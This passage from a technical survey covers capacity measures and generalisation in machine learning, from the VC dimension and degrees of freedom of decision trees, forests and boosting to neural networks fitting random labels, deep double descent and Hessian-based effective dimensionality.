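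Proving that this many features are enough is harder, but small cases are easy to check. Three features should shatter four points, because C(4, 2) = 6. Let the first feature rank the points A, B, C, D, the second B, D, A, C and the third A, D, B, C. Cutting each ranking in the middle gives all three ways to divide the points into pairs, and cutting off either end of the first two rankings isolates each point. These splits and the two labellings that give every point the same label cover all 16 labellings.

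On a hundred features, a decision stump has a VC dimension of 9, compared with 101 for a half-space. A stump can split on any feature, but on only one, so its VC dimension grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of features.

A categorical feature can give a tree more capacity than a real-valued feature does with the same number of splits. The CART algorithm, which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, can send any subset of a feature's categories to the left branch of a split. With 20 categories, there are over a million such rules. A stump, which has a single split and two leaves, can shatter 20 points, one from each category, if it splits on this feature, but only two points if it splits on a real-valued feature.

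For larger trees, Leboeuf and colleagues count the ways a tree can divide m points into two groups, working from the top split down. Suppose the top split sends k points left. It can do this in at most 2ℓ ways, or C(m, k) if that is smaller. Let the left subtree be able to divide its points into two groups in a ways, and the right subtree in b ways. The whole tree can then produce at most 1 + 2a + 2b + 2ab divisions for each top split:

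- The 1 counts the case in which each side forms a single group.
- The 2a and 2b count the cases in which only one side is divided, since the undivided side can join either of the two groups.
- The 2ab counts the cases in which both sides are divided, since their groups can pair up in two ways.

Adding these up over k, and halving the total if the two subtrees have the same shape, gives an upper bound on the number of ways the tree can divide m points. Shattering m points takes 2^(m−1) − 1 divisions, so if the bound is smaller than that, the VC dimension is less than m. With ten features, the VC dimension is at most 16 for a tree with three leaves and at most 21 for a balanced tree with four.

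In general, the VC dimension of a tree with L leaves and ℓ features is at most of order L ln(Lℓ). It is also at least L, because the tree can cut one feature into L intervals and give each interval any label. The dimension therefore grows at most a little faster than the number of leaves, and only slowly with the number of features. For a tree with 100 leaves, going from ten features to a thousand raises L ln(Lℓ) by about two thirds.

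### Degrees of freedom and the search for splits

We can also count degrees of freedom for regression trees. If we fix the partition into M leaves before seeing any labels, and each leaf predicts the mean of its labels, the tree has exactly M degrees of freedom, one per leaf.

The degrees of freedom are much higher when the algorithm searches for the partition. Wang and colleagues repeatedly simulated 100 examples, grew unpruned trees on them, and estimated the degrees of freedom from the covariances between labels and fitted values.

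| Splits from top to bottom | Leaves | Degrees of freedom, 1 feature | 5 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.8 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 19.8 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 29.0 | 42.1 | 48.5 |

With ten features, a stump uses about ten degrees of freedom even though it predicts only two values, because the algorithm picks, from up to 990 splits, the one that best fits the labels, including their noise. A tree with 16 leaves uses nearly half as many degrees of freedom as there are examples. By Efron's optimism theorem, its training error is on average 0.97σ² below its error on new labels. Using the number of leaves as the degrees of freedom would give a gap of 0.32σ².

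The excess of a tree's degrees of freedom over its leaf count cannot keep growing as the tree gains leaves. A tree with 100 leaves, one for each training example, interpolates the data, so it has exactly 100 degrees of freedom however the algorithm chose the splits.

More data allows more possible thresholds, so the degrees of freedom added by searching for them can also depend on the sample size. Spuck and Berger (2026), in *A tool to determine the degrees of freedom*, measured this in a related model, a linear regression in which a coefficient can change when another feature crosses a threshold. With two features and one split, the search added 3.4 degrees of freedom at both 100 and 1,000 examples. With ten features and five splits, it added 33.9 at 100 examples and 44.0 at 1,000. The larger model's total degrees of freedom rose from 50 to 60, but fell from 50% to 6% of the number of examples.

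Spuck and Berger fitted a formula to these simulations that predicts the degrees of freedom from the numbers of splits, features and examples. When they used it in a criterion for choosing the number of splits, they got more accurate choices and better predictions than by counting free parameters. Their simulated labels were pure noise, but they cite Ye's earlier finding that the true relationship makes little difference to the degrees of freedom of tree methods. This is an advantage over best-subset selection, where the true weights can change the degrees of freedom drastically. If Ye's finding holds, we can estimate a tree's dimension in advance and use the ratio to predict overfitting.

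### Pruning

A common way to limit a tree's size is to grow it too large and then cut it back. Cost-complexity pruning, introduced with CART, puts a price α on each leaf and looks for the subtree that minimises

total squared training error + α × number of leaves

In the example with labels 1, 2, 8 and 9, the middle split lowers the error by 49 and each of the two later splits lowers it by 0.5. If the penalty per leaf is below 0.5, all four leaves are worth keeping. Between 0.5 and 49, only the middle split is worth keeping, and above 49 the best tree is a single leaf. Raising the penalty always gives a sequence of smaller trees, each contained in the one before. Practitioners usually choose the penalty by cross-validation.

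Under Mallows's Cp, the penalty is 2σ² per degree of freedom, so it would be 2σ² per leaf if each leaf used one degree of freedom. In the simulations with ten features, the first split adds 8.9 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a penalty of about 18σ² for one extra leaf. Going from eight leaves to 16 adds only 1.7 per leaf, or about 3.4σ². No single penalty per leaf matches both, which is one reason to set it by cross-validation instead of by formula.

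Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method closely related to trees, does use a fixed penalty. It builds a regression from lines that bend at chosen points, and common software adds two or three degrees of freedom for each bend to account for the search over possible bends. Wang and colleagues found that the resulting count differed from the simulated degrees of freedom in every setting they tried. Adjusting the penalty until the two agreed improved predictions, most clearly with many features. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation did slightly better.

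Another standard technique, reduced-error pruning, keeps some examples out of training and removes any branch that does not reduce the error on them. Both techniques use up data or computing time to estimate the true risk. Leboeuf and colleagues instead calculate a bound on the true risk from the training error and the number of ways a tree of a given shape can divide the examples, and they prune to lower the bound. They compared two bound-based methods with cost-complexity and reduced-error pruning on 25 data sets that varied in size, feature types and number of classes. They report that both bound-based methods clearly outperformed the standard ones, without cross-validation.

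This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim about dimension. Within one family of models (trees pruned from the same large tree), a measure of dimension relative to the number of examples helped identify the ones that predicted well. Pruning doesn't need a tight bound because it only compares trees with each other, and a bound that overstates every tree's risk by the same factor still ranks them correctly.

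### Double descent in forests and boosting

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. In Breiman's standard version (2001), each tree trains on a bootstrap sample and each split considers only a random subset of the features, so the trees differ. If every split can use all the features, the method is bagging.

Belkin and colleagues included forests in their double descent experiments. They used 10,000 MNIST images, left out the bootstrap so that a single tree could interpolate the training data, and let each split choose among 28 of the 784 pixels. They first raised the maximum number of leaves in one tree until it fitted the training data, then added more trees of that size. The test error, plotted against the total number of leaves, peaked near the interpolation threshold and fell again as they added trees. The curve kept this shape in other experiments with the bootstrap,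 although it then took several trees to interpolate the data.

Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for boosting, which adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors and multiplying its predictions by a learning rate. They used trees of at most ten leaves and a learning rate of 0.85, which is high enough to reach interpolation quickly. Once the training error was close to zero, they began averaging several independently boosted models. The squared error on test images rose strongly before the interpolation threshold and fell after it. At a learning rate of 0.1, the double descent was less apparent.

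Belkin and colleagues attribute the fall to smoothing. Each fully grown tree interpolates the data with abrupt jumps. The jumps are in different places in different trees, so their average also interpolates the data but is smoother.

In their 2023 reanalysis, Curth and colleagues point out that the experimenters changed the model at the peak. The horizontal axis measures the size of one tree up to the threshold and the number of trees beyond it. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves and kept the number of trees fixed, the error either fell or followed a U-shaped curve. When they varied only the number of trees, it fell and then levelled off. The boosting experiment gave the same pattern, with the number of boosting rounds in place of the number of leaves.

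The peak therefore occurs where the experimenter stops adding leaves and starts adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier, as in linear regression. Interpolation matters in the original experiment only because a tree cannot grow beyond it, so the experimenter has to switch to adding trees.

### Total leaves and average leaves

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, repeated the forest experiment and found that a tree of about 2,000 leaves fits all 10,000 images, because many leaves contain several images of the same digit. Twenty such trees have about 40,000 leaves, or four per training image. If the total number of leaves measured a forest's dimension, the classical explanation would predict severe overfitting.

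Buschjäger and Morik, whose work Curth and colleagues cite, argue from results in learning theory that the average number of leaves per tree describes a forest's complexity better than the total number does. If the horizontal axis showed this average, it would end at the peak, because the average stays at 2,000 however many trees there are. All the later forests would be at that same point on the axis, with different test errors.

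Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a space can match random labels of +1 and −1, gives the clearest reason for using the average. An average of trees matches a set of random labels exactly as well as the individual trees do on average, so it cannot match them better than the best tree does. Averaging therefore never raises Rademacher complexity, even though it adds thousands of leaves.

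This argument explains why adding trees does no harm, but not why it helps. Curth and colleagues note that Buschjäger and Morik found no reduction in Rademacher complexity when going from single trees to forests, so this measure cannot explain why forests predict better.

The same argument doesn't apply to boosting, which adds trees instead of averaging them. Each new tree corrects errors left by the previous ones, so the sum can fit labels that no single small tree could. For boosted trees, the total number of leaves is a more reasonable guide to how closely the model can fit its data.

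### Why forests resist overfitting

Wyner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that forests succeed because they interpolate. They argued that fully grown trees fit a noisy label exactly, but averaging limits its effect to a small neighbourhood of that example. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, object that the average of many regression trees almost never reproduces every label, because each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the examples. They add that the explanation applies equally well to bagging, which often predicts worse than a random forest. And if interpolation were the reason, forests should do best on data with little noise, but Mentch and Zhou found that their advantage over bagging was greatest on noisy data.

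Their explanation is that restricting the features at each split works like a ridge penalty, lowering the degrees of freedom and so the forest's ability to fit noise. They estimated the degrees of freedom of forests in four simulated problems with up to 1,000 features; the three linear problems had between 100 and 500 examples. At every limit on the number of leaves, forests had fewer degrees of freedom when their splits could choose among fewer features, and bagging had the most. Every forest had more degrees of freedom than leaves per tree, because searching for the splits also adds degrees of freedom.

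If this is right, the restriction should help most when the labels are noisy. Mentch and Zhou compared bagging with forests that considered a third of the features at each split, varying the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true values divided by that of the noise) from 0.05 to 6. The forests' advantage was larger at low ratios, and bagging eventually did better as the ratio rose. The best share of features to consider also rose with the ratio. The restriction also helped most with noisy labels on 15 real data sets to which they added increasing amounts of noise.

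However, degrees of freedom cannot explain why a forest predicts better than one of its own trees. The covariance between a label and an average of the trees' predictions is the average of each tree's covariance with that label. A forest therefore has the same expected degrees of freedom as a single tree grown in the same way, however many trees it contains. Restricting the features lowers the degrees of freedom because it changes how each tree grows.

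In 2024, Curth and colleagues tested this on one of Mentch and Zhou's simulated problems, with five features and 500 training examples. With small trees and bootstrapping, the degrees of freedom depended on the share of features considered at each split but not on the number of trees, although the test error fell as trees were added. With fully grown trees and bootstrapping, the degrees of freedom were almost the same for every forest. Without bootstrapping, they were identical, because every fully grown tree reproduces all 500 labels. The forests' errors at new inputs still differed widely.

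Covariances at the training inputs measure only how much each label affects its own fitted value. Test-time effective parameters measure how widely a prediction averages over the training labels, so they do reflect the effect of adding trees. Suppose one training example has both features equal to 0 and the label 0, and another has both features equal to 1 and the label 10. A tree can separate them equally well by splitting on either feature. At a new input with features 0.2 and 0.9, a tree that splits on the first feature predicts 0, and a tree that splits on the second predicts 10. Each tree puts all its weight on one label, so its test-time effective parameter count is 2, the number of training examples. The average of the two trees predicts 5 and puts a weight of 1/2 on each label, so its count is 1. At the two training inputs, both trees and their average still return the exact labels.

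Averaging can also help when the labels contain no noise. If the true value in this example is five times the sum of the features, it is 5.5 at the new input. The single trees are off by 5.5 and 4.5, and their average by 0.5. Curth and colleagues found that forests predicted better than single trees at new inputs when the labels were noise-free. They attribute part of this to the larger hypothesis space of forests, which contains averages that no single fully grown tree can represent. The larger space reduces the error here because averaging also changes which function the method picks from it.

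In their simulations, the test-time count fell as the forest gained trees or as its splits became more random, but the lowest count did not give the lowest error. With 50 fully grown trees, making the splits more random lowered the error at first, then raised it once the trees became too random to follow the signal. The count measures only how widely the predictions average, not whether they average over the right examples.

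Forests with at most 100, 200 and 500 leaves per tree had very different training errors but almost the same error at new inputs. In boosting with a learning rate of 0.05, the test-time count rose with every added tree, unlike in forests.

Curth and colleagues conclude that the two accounts of forests are compatible. If the trees were identical, averaging them would change nothing, so the smoothing that Wyner and colleagues describe depends on the randomness that Mentch and Zhou emphasise. The smoothing also occurs, more weakly, in forests that don't interpolate. Mentch and Zhou's measurements remain good evidence about how random each split should be, but their measure doesn't explain the benefit of averaging, which was the original reason for building forests.

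### Forests and Bayesian trees on clean and random labels

A November 2026 study by Cheng and Spiegel compares forests with another way of averaging trees. Universal compression is the study of codes that stay short for every source of data in some set. A model that assigns probability q to an outcome can encode it in −ln q units called nats, so its average code length on test data equals its cross-entropy, a standard classification loss.

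Using this link, they bound the excess test loss of a single fitted model by four terms. The first, the minimax regret, is the unavoidable excess loss from not knowing which source in the set produced the data, and it can only rise as the set grows. The second is the gap between the fitted model and a Bayesian average, which weights every model by how well it agrees with the data and a prior. The other two cover errors in the set of models and in the choice of prior. In a small example where they can calculate each term, a histogram fitted to 64 points, the regret rises with the number of bins and the gap has a peak. They propose that this gap is a major cause of the peak in double descent.

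The tree experiment repeated Belkin and colleagues' procedure on 10,000 MNIST images, with up to 20 trees, and measured cross-entropy. The Bayesian comparison was a version of Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which adds up many small trees and puts a prior on their splits and leaf values. It averaged 400 samples of these sums, drawn from 16 separate runs. The experiment was run once with correct training labels and once with entirely random ones, with testing against the correct labels both times.

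With both sets of labels, the forest's test loss rose to a pronounced peak near interpolation and fell sharply as the number of trees grew. The peak was larger with random labels. BART's loss was much lower near interpolation, and with random labels it stayed near ln 10, or 2.3 nats, the loss of a model that gives all ten digits equal probability. No model can do better on random labels, because they contain no information about the digits.

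The size of the forest's peak depends heavily on the choice of loss. A tree whose leaves each contain only one digit gives that digit probability 1 and the others 0. Cheng and Spiegel replace zero with 10⁻¹² to keep the loss finite, so the loss for each wrong answer is about 27.6 nats. A fully grown tree trained on random labels is wrong nine times in ten, which gives an average loss of about 25. If 20 such trees voted independently, the chance that none of them predicted the correct digit would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the loss would be about 5.4. No tree in this forest has learned anything, so the entire drop from 25 to 5.4 comes from less confident predictions.

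The comparison supports the view that the height of the peak depends on the method of prediction as well as the number of leaves. It is weaker evidence for Cheng and Spiegel's explanation, because their theory describes a Bayesian average of classifiers, while their BART model predicts numbers that they clip and rescale into probabilities. They treat the result as an empirical comparison and do not apply their theoretical bound on the gap.

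## Neural networks that can fit random labels

A forest with four leaves per training example can predict well because it averages many trees. A neural network is a single model, yet it often predicts well with dozens of weights per example. It consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies a fixed nonlinear function. Early theory dealt with threshold units, which output +1 or −1 and are therefore half-spaces. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. W is the number of weights, including the constants.

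### Ten examples per weight

*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) extended the classical ratio to networks of threshold units. A unit with k inputs has VC dimension k + 1, which is its number of weights, counting the threshold. For n training inputs, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how many labellings the first unit can produce. Each of those labellings fixes the inputs to the second unit, so the lemma also limits the second unit's labellings, and so on through the network. The number of labellings for the whole network is at most the product of these limits. With N units and W weights in total, the product is at most (eNn/W)^W, so the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(eN).

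For networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output unit), the VC dimension is also at least roughly W. With ten inputs and 20 hidden units, for example, W = 241. Two hidden units can mark out a thin slab, and in ten dimensions a slab can contain any ten points while generally missing the others. The 20 hidden units can therefore form ten slabs that together pick out any 100 points. One of the two labels occurs at most 100 times in any labelling of 200 points, so the network can produce every labelling. Its VC dimension is between 200 and about 2,800.

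Baum and Haussler concluded that, ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with W weights needs about W/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε, or ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this ten-per-weight rule from experience. It gives 2,410 examples for the network with 241 weights. The theorem requires about 680,000, even though it allows errors on 5% of the training examples. Baum and Haussler call its leading constant of 32 an overestimate. They also prove that for some sources of data, every learning algorithm needs at least a constant times W/ε examples.

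### Why depth raises the VC dimension

ReLU networks can have a much higher VC dimension than threshold networks with the same number of weights. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W.

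Depth matters because a weight can store many labels in its digits, as ω did in the sine classifiers, and a deep network has enough layers to read them back. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of ten points, and each input specifies a group and a point within it. The network has one weight per group, and the weight's ten binary digits are the labels of the group's points. The first layer selects the weight for the input's group. Each later block of five layers reads the leading digit and passes the remaining digits on as a single number, and the network outputs the digit for the requested point. By the paper's count, this takes 53 layers and about 1,320 weights, and it can fit any labels for the 10,000 points.

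A threshold unit outputs only one of two values, so it cannot pass on the remaining digits as a single number. The VC dimension of a threshold network with W weights stays of order W log W at any depth. In ReLU networks, weights near the input add more to the upper bound on VC dimension than weights near the output, because more layers can process what they store.

### The random-label experiment

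By these measures, the image classifiers of the 2010s should have overfitted badly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several of them on CIFAR-10. This dataset has 50,000 small colour images for training and another 10,000 for testing, in ten classes. Their main network was a small version of Inception, which is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same small sets of weights across the whole image. It has 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 per training image.

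They trained each network twice, once with the correct labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. Both runs used the same architecture, learning rate and training algorithm. The algorithm was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step of gradient descent from only a few examples. The table gives the results for training without explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

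| Network | Weights | Weights per image | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 33 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 28 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 35 | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 24 | 50.51% | 10.61% |

Training accuracy was 100% in every run except two of the random-label runs, where it was above 99%. The networks trained on random labels did no better on the test set than guessing, which gives 10%, so they learned nothing that carried over to new images. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the test error rose steadily with the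 share of random labels.

The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, where guessing would give 0.1%. Trained on the true labels without regularisation, the same architecture classified 59.8% of the test images correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n examples with k features. The network first combines the features into a single number that differs for every example. It then uses one ReLU unit per example, each of which becomes active just below its example's value. Suppose the examples have the values 1, 2 and 3 and the labels 5, 0 and 2, and the units start at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. At 1 only the first unit is active, so its weight must be 10. At 2 the first unit contributes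 15, so the second needs a weight of −30. At 3 the first two contribute −20 together, so the third needs a weight of 44 to give the label 2. For CIFAR-10 this construction needs about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such weights, but in the experiment ordinary training did find weights that fit random labels.

### The same ratio, opposite results

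The small Inception has a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points when trained on the true labels and 90 points when trained on random labels. The hypothesis space and n are the same in both runs, so any measure computed from them alone, such as the parameter count or the VC dimension, is also the same and cannot explain why only one network predicts well. Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum here because the networks matched random labels almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues add that uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the loss, does not depend on the labels either.

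The classical bounds still hold in both runs, but they exceed 100%, so they rule nothing out. The ratio predicts the result well for random labels but badly for true ones. Under the W/ε rule, reaching 85.75% accuracy should take about 11.6 million images, roughly 230 times as many as the network had.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why it is not enough to reply that training reaches only a small part of the hypothesis space. If that part were small, the gap between training error and true risk would be small for any labels. The true risk on random labels is always high, so the training error would also be high, but it was close to zero. Any smaller space that explains good generalization must therefore depend on the labels.

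Explicit regularisation doesn't resolve the problem either. Random crops of the images and a penalty on large weights raised the small Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. With the weight penalty, this network still fitted random labels perfectly, although AlexNet did not.

### The size of the weights

Researchers knew well before these experiments that networks can work with fewer examples than weights. Bartlett proposed in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* that the size of the weights determines how well a network generalises. Bartlett's measure is the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension that counts only labellings produced with a margin. A class of functions shatters a set of points at scale γ if, for every labelling, some function in the class is at least γ above or below each point's reference value, depending on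 that point's label.

The theorem covers networks of sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly between two limits. If the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most A, the fat-shattering dimension has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of units. This is because a weighted sum of any number of units, with total weight A, can be approximated by an average of k of them, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Extra units therefore make no difference at a coarse enough scale. The error rate on new examples is then at most the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or only narrowly right, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

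This explains how a network with many small weights could generalise, but the bound grows very fast with A. For a fixed scale, the number of examples it requires is proportional to A^(ℓ(ℓ+1)) for a network with ℓ layers. Doubling A raises the requirement 64-fold for two layers and about a billion-fold for five. Zhang and colleagues note that the bound does not cover ReLU networks, and that the size of the weights can be a poor guide even in linear models. On MNIST, a minimum-norm fit had a weight vector of length about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a preprocessing step the length rose to 390, but the error fell to 0.6%. (The preprocessing changes the features, so the two lengths are not on quite the same scale.)

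Later bounds for ReLU networks replace W with other measures of weight size, such as how far the weights move from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how two such bounds change with n. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every example, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), while the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. The weights had to move further to fit more examples, and this outweighed the division by √n in the bounds. The bounds scaled better with n when each update used more examples. Bounds based on the parameter count do fall as n grows.

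### When uniform convergence fails

All these bounds rely on uniform convergence, the requirement from the finite-space bound that every function in the space must have an empirical risk close to its true risk. Nagarajan and Kolter use a linear classifier with many more features than examples to prove that this approach can fail even when the requirement is narrowed to the functions that the training algorithm returns.

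In their example, a few features carry the label and D other features are Gaussian noise with a total variance of 32 per input. After training from zero weights with one gradient step per example, the signal contributes 4 to the output on every input, toward the correct label. If D is 1,000 times n, the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1 on a new input, so the classifier errs on about one new input in 25,000. On a training input, the noise contributes about 32 toward its training label, because the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise.

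If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the noise contributes −32, the output is about −28 in the direction of the correct label, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed data set is just as likely as the original. Uniform convergence requires the classifier to do about as well on all typical data sets, including the reversed one, as it does on new inputs. The bound is therefore close to 100% even though the true error is close to zero. As in benign overfitting, the part of the fit that memorises the training set hardly affects predictions on new inputs.

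Nagarajan and Kolter found the same failure in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell roughly like 1/√n as they raised the number of training points, n, from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the network got all of the moved points wrong.

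The theorem covers two-sided bounds, which limit how far the true risk can be from the empirical risk in either direction. A guarantee needs only to stop the true risk from being much higher than the empirical risk, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make existing methods one-sided. The theorem also does not cover training with explicit regularisation, such as a weight penalty. It does show that counting only the functions that training returns does not always give a useful dimension.

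### Optimiser or architecture

Something still has to favour good functions among the many that fit the training data. It could be SGD, or it could be the architecture, if most weight settings that fit the data also predict well. Peleg and Hein (2024) separated the two in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fitted every training label. This is feasible only for tiny problems. Their main example uses LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish the digits 0 and 7, with 16 training images.

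The randomly drawn networks classified 82.8% of test images correctly on average, compared with 96.3% for networks trained by SGD and 50% for guessing. An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues found little difference between the two methods. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the study's starting weights, which were so large that the loss was almost zero as soon as the network fitted the labels, and training effectively stopped. With those starting weights, SGD reached only 83.6%.

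Peleg and Hein then made the networks larger. Widening the layers improved the networks trained by SGD and left the randomly drawn ones about the same. Adding layers made the randomly drawn networks worse, and those trained by SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Both changes raise W/n, which correctly predicts the effect of depth but not that of width. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for training sets this small. With plenty of data, deeper networks often do better.

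Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that randomly drawn networks can generalise when a much smaller network explains the labels. Suppose the large network has ten layers of 1,000 units, and a network with three layers of ten units would be enough. The large network can contain a copy of the small one while its other units always output zero, so the weights leading out of those units can take any value. Only about 1% of the large network's roughly 9 million weights have to be close to particular values.

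A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−tn). For large enough n, the networks that are wrong this often and still fit the data occupy far less of the weight space than the copies of the small network, so a randomly drawn network that fits the data almost certainly predicts well. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, its error is at most the product of the two widths and the two depths, divided by n. In the example, this product is 300,000, while the VC dimension of the full space is on the order of 90 million.

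This bound can separate the two runs of the random-label experiment, because no small network fits random labels. However, it depends on a learning rule that nobody can carry out at scale, as Madhow and Wang acknowledge. Also, if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error is roughly that share multiplied by the width of the large network. At a width of 1,000, the bound is useful only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

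### Deep double descent

A network's relevant capacity might also depend on how long it trains and which labels it has to fit. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which its average training error is close to zero, which in practice they take to mean at most 10%. For regression on random Fourier features, this number equals p. For a neural network, it rises with width and training time and falls when the labels are noisier.

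They hypothesize that test error depends on how this capacity compares with n. When the capacity is well below or well above n, raising it lowers the test error. When the two are about equal, raising the capacity can increase the test error. They tested this by varying width, training time and n separately.

- **Width.** They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. As they widened the layers, the test error fell, rose to a peak near the point where the network could just fit the training set, and fell again.
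- **Training time.** With 20% of the labels wrong, the error of a large ResNet18 followed the same pattern over thousands of passes through the data. A medium-sized network did best if training stopped early, and a small one kept improving.
- **Training-set size.** On German-to-English translation, some networks did worse after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. The extra sentences moved the peak towards larger networks, and these networks were then close to it.

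The position of the peak is good evidence that capacity depends on the training procedure. Adding label noise moved the peak towards larger networks, although the architecture and n stayed the same. The VC dimension does not depend on the labels, so it cannot predict that shift. It also cannot predict a peak during training, because training does not change the hypothesis space.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that when a network can only just fit its training data, very few of the functions it can represent do so, and fitting a few wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and SGD finds one that distorts its predictions less. Other researchers have proved this for linear models, but for deep networks it is still an intuition. Wilson adds that past the peak in test error, larger networks can be more compressible.

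Double descent is strongest with wrong labels. Without them, the CIFAR-10 curves had a plateau instead of a peak, though a peak remained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Double descent often disappears when training stops at the best moment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Allerbo and Schön suspect that one of the earlier neural-network examples, on MNIST, is an artefact, because its second descent begins exactly where the method of setting the starting weights changes. This objection does not apply to the ResNets, which used the same default method at every width.

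The ratio that matters is therefore effective model complexity divided by n, rather than dimension divided by n. It locates the peak in test error, and the error is lower on both sides of the peak, whereas in the classical account overfitting grows with the ratio. The hypothesis is also informal, since Nakkiran and colleagues have no principled way to choose the 10% limit and cannot say in advance how wide the region around the peak is.

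This capacity also doesn't explain the random-label experiment. The small Inception fitted all 50,000 images whether the labels were correct or random, so its effective model complexity was at least 50,000 in both runs. Telling the runs apart by this measure would require adding images until the network could no longer fit them all. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) reports such measurements. Networks could fit many more correctly labelled examples than randomly labelled ones, and the size of the gap predicted how well they generalised.

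## Measuring the dimension a trained network uses

In the random-label experiment, one network generalised and another memorised, although both came from the same hypothesis space. The size of the space therefore cannot explain the difference, and many researchers now ask how much of the space a particular trained network uses. This can be far less than the parameter count suggests, because weights can be redundant. For example, the model y = abx has two weights, a and b, but its predictions depend only on their product, so data can determine only one number. Large networks have much more redundancy of this kind.

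### Curvature of the training loss

If a small change to the trained weights in some direction raises the training loss sharply, the data have determined the weights in that direction. If the loss barely changes, they have not. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. In 1992 David MacKay used them to count the determined directions in a neural network. If c is the curvature in one direction, the effective dimensionality is

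N_eff = Σ c/(c + α)

The constant α sets how close to zero we expect the weights to be before seeing any data. In Bayesian terms, the weight along a direction with curvature c has variance 1/α before training and about 1/(c + α) afterwards, so the data removed about c/(c + α) of the initial variance. With α = 10, curvatures of 1,000, 10 and 0.1 contribute 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, for a total of 1.5. In linear regression the Hessian is XᵀX, and the sum equals the degrees of freedom of ridge regression with penalty α.

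Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied the measure to modern networks. They first checked that flat directions are redundant, using a network with 2,181 weights that separates two classes of points in the plane. Moving the weights by half the length of the weight vector within the 500 flattest directions changed none of the predicted labels. A move about a hundred times shorter within the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

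They then trained ResNet18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-100. The full Hessian of such a network is too large to store, so they estimated N_eff from 100 eigenvalues, which the Lanczos method can find without storing it. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, N_eff and the test loss both fell as the width grew. They also varied width and depth together. Among convolutional networks that fitted the training data, deeper ones had lower N_eff and lower test loss than wide, shallow ones with the same number of weights.

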